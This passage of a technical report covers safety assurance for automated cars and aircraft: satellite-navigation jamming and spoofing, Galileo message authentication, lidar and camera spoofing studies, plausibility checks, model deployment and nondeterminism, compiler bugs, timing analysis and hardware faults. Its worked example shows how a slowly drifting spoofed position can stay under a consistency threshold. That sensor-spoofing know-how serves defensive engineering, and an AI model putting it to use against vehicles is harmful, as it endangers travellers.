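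Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation have both become common in aviation. According to the International Air Transport Association, IATA (2026), reports of jamming in 2025 were 67 per cent above the 2023 level, and reports of spoofing were 193 per cent above it. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), which uses data recorded from aircraft instead of voluntary reports, gives 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The small rise in 2025 is weak evidence that interference is levelling off, because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for this data programme.

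GNSS interference is much worse than average in some regions. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that it had affected nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) monitors the problem through the position reports that aircraft broadcast. Each report includes a quality grade from 0 (uncertain by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (within 7.5 metres), and EASA uses 7 as the boundary between good and bad. It counts an aircraft only if its signal was good for long enough earlier in the flight, and looks for several affected aircraft in the same area. Two successive positions that imply an impossible speed suggest spoofing. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 affected airspace regions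 for the previous seven days and 49 for the previous thirty.

A false position spreads to other systems. The terrain warning system may issue a pull-up warning when there is no mountain, and EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) mentions uncoordinated climbs among the side effects for air traffic control. Receivers may also keep malfunctioning after the interference ends. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, those exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A geofenced drone may have only its satellite receiver, without the crews, controllers and other navigation aids that airliners can fall back on.

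### What Galileo authenticates

Since 24 July 2025, the European Union's Galileo satellites have offered a partial defence called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It protects the navigation message, which contains each satellite's orbit and clock data. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), many receivers need only new software to use it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, describe the procedure. Galileo's operators prepare a chain of secret keys in which each key is the hash of the next:

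Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ).

The satellites release the keys in the order K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. Anyone can hash a newly released key and check that the result is the previous one, back to a root key that the operators have signed, but nobody can work out the next key in advance. A satellite first broadcasts its data with a tag,

tag = truncate(MAC(K, m)),

where K is a key that it has not yet released and m contains the navigation data, the time and the satellites' identities. The receiver stores both. Normally about half a minute later the key arrives, and the receiver checks it against the chain, computes the tag itself and compares the two. Once a key is public, anyone can forge tags with it, so the receiver also needs an independent clock to reject data that arrive too late.

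The tag does not cover the signal's travel time, from which the receiver calculates its distance to the satellite. An attacker can rebroadcast the genuine message with altered timing. One microsecond of extra delay adds 300 metres to the apparent distance, and the tag still matches. A matching tag also comes half a minute late, and in that time a car at 60 km/h travels 500 metres.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that cannot affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. It also states that there are currently no plans to certify receivers. So OSNMA can support a safety case as one check among several, but a developer cannot cite it as proof of position.

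Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service would close part of the gap. Galileo would encrypt a second signal and publish short pieces of it in advance, encrypted again with future OSNMA keys. The receiver would record the signal at the stated times, decrypt the pieces when the keys arrive, and check that they match the recording at the expected delay. Wang and colleagues built a simulator because the service is still under development and few researchers have access to real signals. It checks one piece of 4 to 16 milliseconds in every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, which covers 0.4 to 16 per cent of the signal. Varying the start times makes it harder for a spoofer to avoid detection by pausing its attack during checks, but complicates the receiver's schedule.

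### Spoofed lidar and cameras

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so another laser can interfere with it, as a radio transmitter can with a satellite receiver. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this on a moving car. Their equipment automatically tracked and aimed at the car's lidar from up to 110 metres away, and sent laser pulses that removed a real obstacle from its measurements. With the car at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the obstacle. A car at that speed that first detects an obstacle 20 metres away, with the same reaction time and brakes as before, hits it at about 36 km/h.

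The experiment is strong evidence that laboratory attacks on lidar can carry over to the road. It took specialised tracking equipment, and the laser would not have affected a radar or a camera. But in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues deceived cameras by projecting pictures of people and road signs, which commercial driver-assistance systems treated as real. Message authentication codes and checksums do not help against either attack, because the false data enter through the lens.

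### Testing whether the measurements agree

The simplest plausibility check compares a value with physical limits. If a car's reported position jumps 300 metres in a tenth of a second, the position is wrong. Many satellite receivers also check whether their measurements are consistent with each other, since they usually receive signals from more satellites than they need. A flight-software company quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* warns that a spoofer can pass that check by imitating the whole set of signals consistently.

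A stronger test uses a separate sensor. Let r be the list of differences between two estimates of the same quantities, and S the covariance matrix, which describes how large those differences normally are and how they vary together. The test computes

rᵀS⁻¹r

and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the car compares the obstacle's position according to the camera with its position according to a radar, both ahead and to the side. The normal differences are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction, so S has 4 and 4 on its diagonal. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of comparisons. The tilted camera puts the obstacle 6 metres too far ahead, so r = (6, 0) and

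6²/4 + 0²/4 = 9,

which passes. An error of 7 metres would score 12.25 and fail.

With random noise on top, a constant error of 6 metres would push about 55 per cent of comparisons over the threshold, so the car would soon notice it. A slow drift is harder to detect if the software keeps correcting its estimate with the measurements it is supposed to check. Suppose that navigation software with the same S and threshold makes ten comparisons a second, each time between its own estimate and the satellite position, and then moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that position. A spoofer starts from the true position and shifts it by 0.5 metres a second, or 5 centimetres per comparison. The estimate soon follows at the same speed, lagging by

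0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 metres.

The score settles at 0.5²/4 ≈ 0.06, far below 9.21. After a minute, the estimate is almost 30 metres off.

Adding up the differences over time makes the lag easier to detect. After N comparisons, the constant lag adds up to 0.5N metres, while independent random errors of 2 metres typically add up to only 2√N. The accumulated lag reaches three times the noise, enough to stand out, when 0.5N = 6√N, which gives N = 144. That takes about 14 seconds, by which time the position is 7 metres off. A spoofer who shifts the position ten times more slowly can cause a larger error before being detected. The lag is then only 5 centimetres, so detection takes 14,400 comparisons, or 24 minutes, by which time the error has reached 72 metres.

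An independent reference limits this. Inertial navigation calculates position from the vehicle's own accelerations and rotations, so a false radio signal cannot affect it directly. But inertial systems also drift, typically by one nautical mile an hour in an airliner. That is about 0.5 metres a second, the same rate as the spoofer in the example, so the crew could not tell from a disagreement between the inertial and satellite positions which one was drifting. If the aircraft uses satellite positions to correct its inertial system, the false position also corrupts the reference.

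Ground-based radio beacons don't have that problem. Writing for IATA in late 2026, Careen argued in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that governments should keep them until robust alternatives are in place. EASA and EUROCONTROL likewise assume that interference will persist. They list work on standards for making better use of several position sources and for receivers that recover after leaving the affected area.

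### Detecting unfamiliar input

Sensor readings can be consistent even when the model has never learned to handle the scene. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign reader to distinguish the possible reasons. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs, are best suited to the first two cases.

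One approach checks the operating conditions instead of the pictures. Christensen and colleagues, whose work on defining operational conditions from data appeared above, treat each recorded set of valid conditions as a point. Every point i gives a new set of conditions x a closeness αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)).

With two nearby points at 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The developers set the threshold using valid data that they held back. If they allow 1 per cent false exclusions and have 1,000 such records, about ten may fall below the threshold. Setting the threshold this way controls false alarms but not misses. The method excludes every invalid condition that the developers supply, but it may miss conditions that nobody recorded.

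For pictures, the detector usually works from the network's internal values. In *ReAct* (2021), Sun, Guo and Li tested such a method on a network trained on ImageNet. Unfamiliar pictures sometimes drive a few internal values very high and make the network look confident, so the method caps those values before calculating a familiarity score. The researchers set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and then tested the method on pictures from outside the network's 1,000 classes.

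| Unfamiliar pictures | Missed when using the network's plain confidence | Missed with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 55.0% | 20.4% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 70.8% | 24.2% |
| Scenes (Places) | 74.0% | 33.9% |
| Surface textures | 68.0% | 47.3% |

Neither error rate would be acceptable in the car. At ten pictures a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means 30 false alarms a minute, and a looser threshold would let even more unfamiliar pictures through. The detector can wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but consecutive pictures are so similar that the same mistake often repeats. A score like this is more useful for choosing which pictures to send back to the developers than for deciding when to brake.

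It also gives little protection against a good forgery. If a laser removes an obstacle from the lidar's measurements, the remaining data can look like an ordinary empty road, which is common in the training data.

### Sending data back for retraining

Developers use pictures from the fleet to fill gaps in the training data, but the detector's errors can affect which pictures they receive. If cars upload a scene only when the detector finds an obstacle or is unsure, developers never see the obstacles that it confidently misses.

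Automatic labelling makes this worse. Suppose that the developers have 1,000 correctly labelled pictures of cyclists at dusk. The fleet sends 9,000 more, and the current detector labels them but misses one cyclist in ten. The developers then train the next version on 10,000 pictures, 900 of which have a cyclist labelled as empty road. A test against labels from the same source would not reveal these errors. An attacker can also poison the training data simply by putting a sticker where the fleet will photograph it.

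To break the loop, the cars need upload triggers that don't rely on the detector alone, such as a driver braking hard when the detector has reported nothing, or a disagreement between sensors. The cars should also send a random sample of ordinary driving for people to label. By the 3/p rule, that sample needs about 30,000 obstacles to reveal a miss rate of one in 10,000.

Aviation has a similar problem with voluntary reports. A manager at Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, told Aviation Week that EASA had recorded 6,000 spoofing events in 2024 and that the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. Under EASA's current guidance, airlines should report all spoofing but need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, because such reports add little to the broadcast data. The number of jamming reports could therefore fall even if the interference does not change. Automatic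 logs avoid this problem if they contain enough data to reconstruct the event.

| What to log | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from before and after the event, with capture times | Whether the input was false, late or unfamiliar |
| Versions of the model, software, map and calibration | Which other vehicles may have the same fault |
| Failed CRCs, authentication codes and time limits | Whether the network was faulty or under attack |
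| Consistency scores, including those that passed | Whether a slow drift was building up |
| The detector's output and the actions of car and driver | Whether the error affected safety |

A camera that takes ten one-megabyte pictures a second fills 36 gigabytes an hour, so a car cannot keep everything. It can continuously overwrite the recording, save the last half-minute when something triggers an upload, and keep the much smaller scores and version numbers for months. Hodge and colleagues want operators to log every violation of a safety requirement, because one violation can invalidate the safety case. They also recommend that developers decide before deployment how to respond to each alert, from the immediate action to the eventual correction.

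## Turning a trained model into predictable software

A model can receive an uncorrupted image and still give a wrong answer if the car's computer doesn't perform the calculation the engineers tested. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which engineers produce by adapting the trained model to its target platform. The car runs the inference model, but developers usually measure the obstacle detector's miss rate on the trained model.

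### From the training computer to the car

The training program holds the network in its own internal form, and an exporter converts it to an exchange format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which lists the operations, the connections between them and the weights. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, note that ONNX leaves out critical details of some operations and doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number type. Two programs that both follow the format can therefore give different answers. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, also had to alter its exported models before the code generators would accept them.

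Steps outside the network can change too. Suppose the training program shrank each picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, but the car's software keeps only every second pixel. The weights arrive intact, but the network receives rougher pictures than those it was trained on.

Quantisation then replaces each weight w with a whole number q = round(w/s), where s is a chosen scale. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24, which stands for 0.24. The rounding error is at most s/2 if q fits in the available storage. One byte holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, so at this scale nothing above 1.27 fits. The network's intermediate values need scales too, and engineers usually set them by running the network on sample pictures. A low sun may later produce a value larger than any in the sample. Depending on the software, 127 + 1 either stays at 127 or wraps around to −128, and wrapping around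 could turn strong evidence of an obstacle into strong evidence of an empty road.

A compiler then translates the network into instructions for the chip, merging operations, reordering loops and calculating constants in advance to save time. The result also relies on libraries of ready-made routines. NVIDIA's cuBLAS, for example, contains many versions of matrix multiplication and selects one according to the chip and the size of the matrices. A library update can therefore change the arithmetic even when the model stays the same. Settings may not affect every routine. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, has a switch that turns off a coarser number format, but Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that this switch has no effect on routines built with Triton, a separate tool.

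Some systems finish this work only when they load the model. An autotuner times several versions of a routine on the device and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types of graphics processor (GPU), it produced the same result on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single device changed the result for one of the nine, because two versions were almost equally fast. A car that runs an autotuner at start-up could therefore run different arithmetic after a restart. The maker can prevent this by tuning once, then saving and signing the compiled program.

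### Why the same model gives different answers

These choices matter because rounding depends on the order of additions. In the earlier example, adding 1 to 100 million had no effect because a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart.

Many networks use coarser numbers, so the problem appears at everyday values. BF16, a 16-bit format, has 8 significant binary digits, so its numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding each small number to 1 in turn leaves the total at 1.

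A network adds up thousands of products for each intermediate value, and a GPU splits the sum among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a language model's results can change with the batch size, the number of inputs that the GPU processes together, because the routines split the sums differently for large and small batches. On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. The article also shows that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, a common explanation for varying results, is not the main cause in language models. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

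The researchers then asked a large language model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token. They got 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the method became part of a widely used inference program.

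The obstacle detector's developers could easily introduce the same difference by testing it on 64 pictures at a time in a data centre, when the car processes one at a time.

Changing the hardware has a larger effect. Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and between 31 and 100 per cent of the problems in each test produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Different text does not always mean a different score. Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one model using BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a mathematics contest with 30 problems and 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points.

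Language models are especially sensitive to rounding differences because each token affects all the later ones. A detector that handles each picture separately doesn't have that problem, but it still compares scores with a threshold. If it reports an obstacle at 0.5 or above, and the same picture scores 0.5001 on one machine and 0.4999 on another, only the first machine reports the obstacle. In the language models that Cooper and colleagues tested, the share of near-ties that flipped was roughly proportional to the rounding noise. Ten times more precision therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, but doesn't guarantee zero.

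To remove the noise itself, the team restricted the main matrix calculations to instructions with fully specified rounding and made the order of additions depend only on the size of the matrices. These calculations then gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three GPUs. Other parts of the program still varied, and in one test a single choice out of 381,426 flipped. The team also found a false alarm caused by one model's standard instructions, which included the current date. When tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs.

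*DiFR* (2025) explains that a verifier can rerun the model and demand an exact match if the device and software are fixed, but needs a statistical comparison if the hardware is mixed. A carmaker that uses one chip and one compiled program can therefore store the expected outputs for a few test pictures and check that every car reproduces them bit for bit. If the carmaker has to allow for rounding differences, it may miss small alterations to the weights, as with the quantised files that Liu and Tsai examined.

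### Compiler bugs

Rounding differences are usually tiny, but a compiler bug can produce an error of any size. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes a program that turns scores into probabilities, adds them up and rounds the total down to a whole number. In exact arithmetic the total is 1, so the compiler replaced the sum with the constant 1. In rounded arithmetic the total can be 0.9999999, which the original program rounds down to 0. The compiled program then returns 1 where the program that the engineers tested returns 0.

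Such errors are common enough to matter. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 296 high-priority bug reports that PyTorch received in the year to April 2025. The compiler was at fault in 138 of them, and in 57 of those the compiled model gave wrong outputs without any error message. The paper then examined 116 silent bugs in detail, and the largest group, about a fifth, involved operations that overwrite data in place to save memory. The compiler had failed to account for two names referring to the same data, so one part of the program could change values that another part still needed.

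Other studies put the share of silent errors among compiler bugs at anywhere from a seventh to two fifths.

| Study | Bugs | Bugs that gave wrong or inconsistent results silently |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the first stage of PyTorch's compiler | 123 | 28 |
| New bugs from tests aimed at optimisation steps | 42 | 6 |
| New bugs from tests of three compilers | 25 | 10 |

The first row comes from *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the second from *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025), and the third from *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*. Users notice crashes more readily than slightly wrong numbers, so bug reports probably understate the share of bugs that silently produce wrong results. None of these counts measures the chance that a particular model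 will trigger a bug.

A compiler bug is a systematic fault in the detector. Engineers can look for it by comparing the outputs of the original and compiled versions on the same pictures, but they need pictures that trigger it, and some bugs appear only with extreme values. Five general-purpose testing tools together found only 33.8 per cent of the silent bugs in the benchmark that Li and colleagues assembled.

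### Exact and approximate replication

Aviation engineers call the goal of this comparison semantics preservation, which means that the device must keep the properties the developers verified in the trained model. Valot and colleagues compare two ways to show this. Let f(x) be the correct answer to input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the device's answer.

In exact replication, f₂(x) equals f₁(x) in every bit for every input, so all earlier test results carry over. Engineers have to show that both versions use the same number formats, the same order for every addition and multiplication, the same approximations for functions such as the exponential, and the same rounding in the processor. A compiler can break the match by keeping an intermediate result in a register with extra digits. Engineers would also have to work out exactly what the training software does, and that software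 changes regularly. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly.

In approximate replication, the engineers allow a difference of up to ε and show that the device would still meet its requirements. For the largest error, this follows from

|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − f(x)| + |f₂(x) − f₁(x)|.

One of the team's test cases was a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 and the requirement allowed 1.0, which left a margin of about 0.44 for the device. The tightest requirement, on how much of the variation in weight the model explains, left only 0.008, so the team used that value as ε. They then tried several number formats on 4,288 test samples.

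| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The reduced formats ran on an ordinary server. In a second network, which calculates loads on an aircraft, the same three formats failed, along with 14-bit integers. Two of those failures are hard to check because the paper reports both errors as 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.015. The team didn't test 8-bit integers, which the obstacle detector uses, so the detector's maker would need separate evidence.

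The detector would also need a different error limit, because its output includes boxes. A predicted box commonly counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Suppose a distant pedestrian measures 20 by 50 pixels, and the trained model draws a box of 16 by 40 inside the true one, sharing a corner. The score is 640/1,000 = 0.64. If the device moves the opposite corner inwards by 3 pixels in each direction, the box measures 13 by 37 and the score falls to 0.48, so the pedestrian counts as missed. For a lorry of 200 by 200 pixels with a predicted box of 160 by 160, the same shift lowers the score only from 0.64 to 0.62. An error limit based mostly on large, nearby vehicles would therefore be too loose for distant pedestrians.

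Engineers can check approximate replication on millions of unlabelled pictures, because they need correct answers only to test the trained model, not to compare the device with it. However, they still check only a sample. By the 3/p rule, 4,288 samples within the limit support a claim that fewer than about one input in 1,400 exceeds it, and only if the samples represent real use. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work might prove mathematically that the device stays within the limit, or that the specification could state how often the device may exceed it.

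### Code generators and qualified tools

Either kind of replication is easier if people can read the software that runs on the device. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes a program that turns an image network into plain C code, which contains the weights as constants and needs only the standard mathematics library. ACETONE, a later generator from ONERA and its partners, is designed specifically for aviation certification. It writes out the layers one after another and reserves all the memory in advance, so a reviewer can follow the calculation from input to output.

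Valot and colleagues used ACETONE and another generator, onnx2c, to put the aircraft-load network on an embedded chip. With compiler optimisation turned off, both versions stayed within 0.0000007 of the trained model. Neither generator supports the type of layer in the weight estimator, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in a commercial design tool, a step that can introduce mistakes.

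A working group called SONNX is drawing up a safety-related profile of ONNX with more precise definitions of its operations. Reviewers could then check a generated routine against a written definition instead of another program's behaviour. A purely mathematical definition would not specify the order of additions, so it would suit approximate replication better than exact replication.

Reviewing C code for 25 million weights by hand is impractical, so the generator's reliability matters. Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can rely on its output without checking all of it. The aviation standard DO-330 sets five levels of tool qualification. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs the third level for level C software. A program that only compares outputs can at worst miss an error, so it needs the fifth and least demanding level. It may therefore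 be cheaper to qualify the comparison program and leave the generator unqualified.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants applicants to qualify the training environment if they rely on it as evidence, but prefers that they rely on it as little as possible. Applicants must also document every transformation between training and inference and show that it doesn't degrade the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot verify this by checking the hardware and software items separately, and must also check the assembled system.

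### Worst-case execution time

An exact answer can still come too late. The detector receives ten pictures a second, so it has 100 milliseconds for each. If it usually takes 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes 400, some answers miss the deadline even though the average time is under 100 milliseconds. Safety engineers therefore want the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given processor for any input and starting state.

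Static analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time without running it. A tool examines every path through the code and uses a model of the processor to add up the longest time each instruction could take. Most neural networks suit this method because their loops repeat a fixed number of times whatever the picture contains. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presents an early set of tools for producing C code that can be analyzed this way, and postpones changes that would improve average speed to avoid making the timing less predictable.

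ACETONE originally used only one processor core. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) divided the layers among several cores according to a fixed timetable and tested this on an image network with parallel branches. On four cores, the calculated limit on execution time fell by only 8 per cent, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two early layers account for 83 per cent of the original limit and gain nothing from the extra cores. In the part with parallel branches, the limit fell by 46 per cent, while measurements on a four-core board showed a gain of 31 per cent.

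These limits do not apply to the board, because the analysis tool has no model of the board's processor and the team calculated them for a simpler chip. The cores can also delay each other because they share the main memory, and the analysis covers this only through an added safety margin. Suppose the detector, running alone, needs 20 milliseconds of calculation and 10 milliseconds of memory transfers per picture. If four cores take turns using the memory, each transfer may have to wait for one from each of the other three. The transfers can then take 40 milliseconds, and the whole picture 60 instead of 30.

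On the board, the cores slowed each other considerably when all four read the input at once, and one later layer took far longer than usual in one of ten measurements. An engineer who took only a few measurements might have missed the slow one.

GPUs are harder still to analyse. They run thousands of threads and switch between them according to rules that manufacturers mostly keep private, so outsiders cannot build the accurate processor model that static analysis requires. The driver software is usually closed-source too. In many embedded computers the GPU shares memory with the CPU cores, and the chip may slow down when it gets hot. According to Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, aviation is only now moving from single-core to multi-core processors and is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

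### Separating programs of different criticality

The detector may also share its computer with programs unrelated to safety. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles in which applications with different assurance levels run on one platform under tight limits on cost, space and power. If an ASIL D braking controller shares a processor with a program that displays song titles, ISO 26262 requires the maker either to develop both to ASIL D or to show that the display program cannot interfere with the brakes.

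Part of that evidence concerns memory. The operating system, or a hypervisor beneath it that runs several operating systems side by side, gives each program its own area of memory. If the display program tries to write outside its area, the processor blocks the attempt and reports an error. Processor time needs similar protection. The scheduler can reserve 2 milliseconds in every 10 for the braking controller, so that a display program stuck in an endless loop cannot use that time.

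Neither measure fully separates programs that run on different cores, because the display program can still flood the shared memory with requests. Some systems count each core's requests and pause the core when it reaches a limit. Sharing a GPU can also cause delays, since the detector may have to wait for a long graphics task to finish. The maker can reserve part of the GPU for safety functions, but that part may still compete with the rest for memory.

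Security functions also use processor time. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that strong encryption and authentication can overload a vehicle's small control computers and make them miss deadlines. They describe a scheduling method, SEDAN, that chooses the key size for each message according to its importance and the time available. The timing analysis should therefore include message authentication codes from the start.

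### Simpler hardware or more measurement

Engineers can respond to these difficulties by using a platform simple enough to analyse. If a small network is written in readable C code and runs on one core, they can calculate a limit on its running time that holds for every possible input, and few other programs can disturb it. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues note that certification costs usually keep even multi-core safety-critical systems to four active cores or fewer.

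Making timing predictable reduces performance. At a billion cycles a second, a program that needed its full limit of 29 billion cycles would take 29 seconds per picture, and the detector has a tenth of a second. A real run may be much faster than its limit, but with a simple processor the maker would probably still have to choose a smaller network that misses more obstacles, and predictable timing would not justify that.

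The alternative is to use a fast, complex chip and measure it extensively. To support a claim that fewer than one picture in a million is late, the 3/p rule requires three million pictures without a late one, or about 83 hours at ten a second. That is feasible, but late pictures tend to come in clusters, when the chip is hot or another program is busy. The engineers have to create those conditions during the test, because 83 hours in a cool laboratory would provide little evidence of how the chip performs in a traffic jam in August. Measurement still cannot demonstrate rates as low as one in a billion per hour.

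Measurement is easier to defend for timing than for numerical errors, because the brake controller can detect a missing answer but cannot detect that a compiler bug has removed a pedestrian from the output. The detector's maker can therefore reasonably use a complex chip if it sets a strict time limit on each answer, freezes the compiled program, library versions and batch size, and runs the final safety tests on the car's own computer. If any of these changes later, the maker has to work out which evidence still holds. An aircraft cannot stop when an answer is late, so the case for a small network on a simple processor is much stronger there.

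## Accidental hardware faults and their effect on neural networks

Tests on the car's own computer show that the hardware worked that day. Later, a particle can flip a bit in memory, a worn circuit can become too slow, or a defect the factory missed can start to cause errors. Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error.

### Radiation, defects and wear

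A memory cell represents a bit by one of two voltages. *Reliability-Centric High-Level Synthesis* (2007) describes how radiation can flip the bit. Alpha particles come from traces of radioactive material in the chip, and cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere. Either can release electric charge near the cell, and if the cell collects more than a critical amount, its bit flips. Engineers call this a soft error because it does no lasting damage, and writing the correct bit back repairs it. A particle can also hit the circuits that do the calculations and cause a brief voltage pulse, which has an effect only if the next circuit stores its input at that moment.

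Other faults are permanent. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace them to defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear over the chip's lifetime. Some of these faults fix a wire at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal, so it sometimes arrives too late and the next circuit stores the wrong value. This may happen only at certain temperatures or voltages, or when the chip processes certain numbers, so a chip can pass a test in a cool workshop and fail on a hot motorway.

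### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 fraction bits f. Its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e−127) × (1 + f/2²³).

For a weight of 0.5, the sign s and fraction f are 0 and the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping a single bit can have very different effects depending on which bit it is.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
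|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) describes how flipping an exponent bit changes a value. Counting from 0 at the lowest exponent bit, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2ʲ) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the highest bit, j is 7 and the factor is 2¹²⁸. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which covers most weights in a typical network, so flipping it nearly always produces an enormous or invalid number.

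The detector's one-byte weights limit the damage. At the earlier scale of 0.01, a weight stored as 24 has a value of 0.24. Flipping its lowest bit changes the value to 0.25, and flipping its highest bit changes it to −1.04. No single flip in a stored weight can change its value by more than 1.28. The scale is a weak point. If the software stores it as a 32-bit floating-point number, one flip can change every weight that uses it.

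### The hardware metrics of ISO 26262

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours. ISO 26262 uses three metrics to judge how well a design copes with random hardware faults.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that cannot lead directly to the hazard. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the formula:

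SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ.

Here λ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, λ_SPF is the rate of dangerous faults in parts with no protection, and λ_RF is the rate of dangerous faults in protected parts that get past the protection.

The latent-fault metric (LFM) is the share of the remaining faults that do not stay hidden. An example of a hidden fault is a broken error-correction circuit, which does no harm by itself but leaves the next flipped bit uncorrected. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate at which such failures violate a safety goal, for example by stopping the car from braking for an obstacle.

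| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| LFM | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| PMHF | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) notes that the PMHF target is only a recommendation at ASIL B. In its electric power steering example, the chip that drives the motor has an estimated failure rate of 28 FIT, and a check on the motor current detects 90 per cent of the chip's faults. That leaves 28 × (1 − 0.9) = 2.8 FIT undetected, more than a quarter of the ASIL D limit for the whole function.

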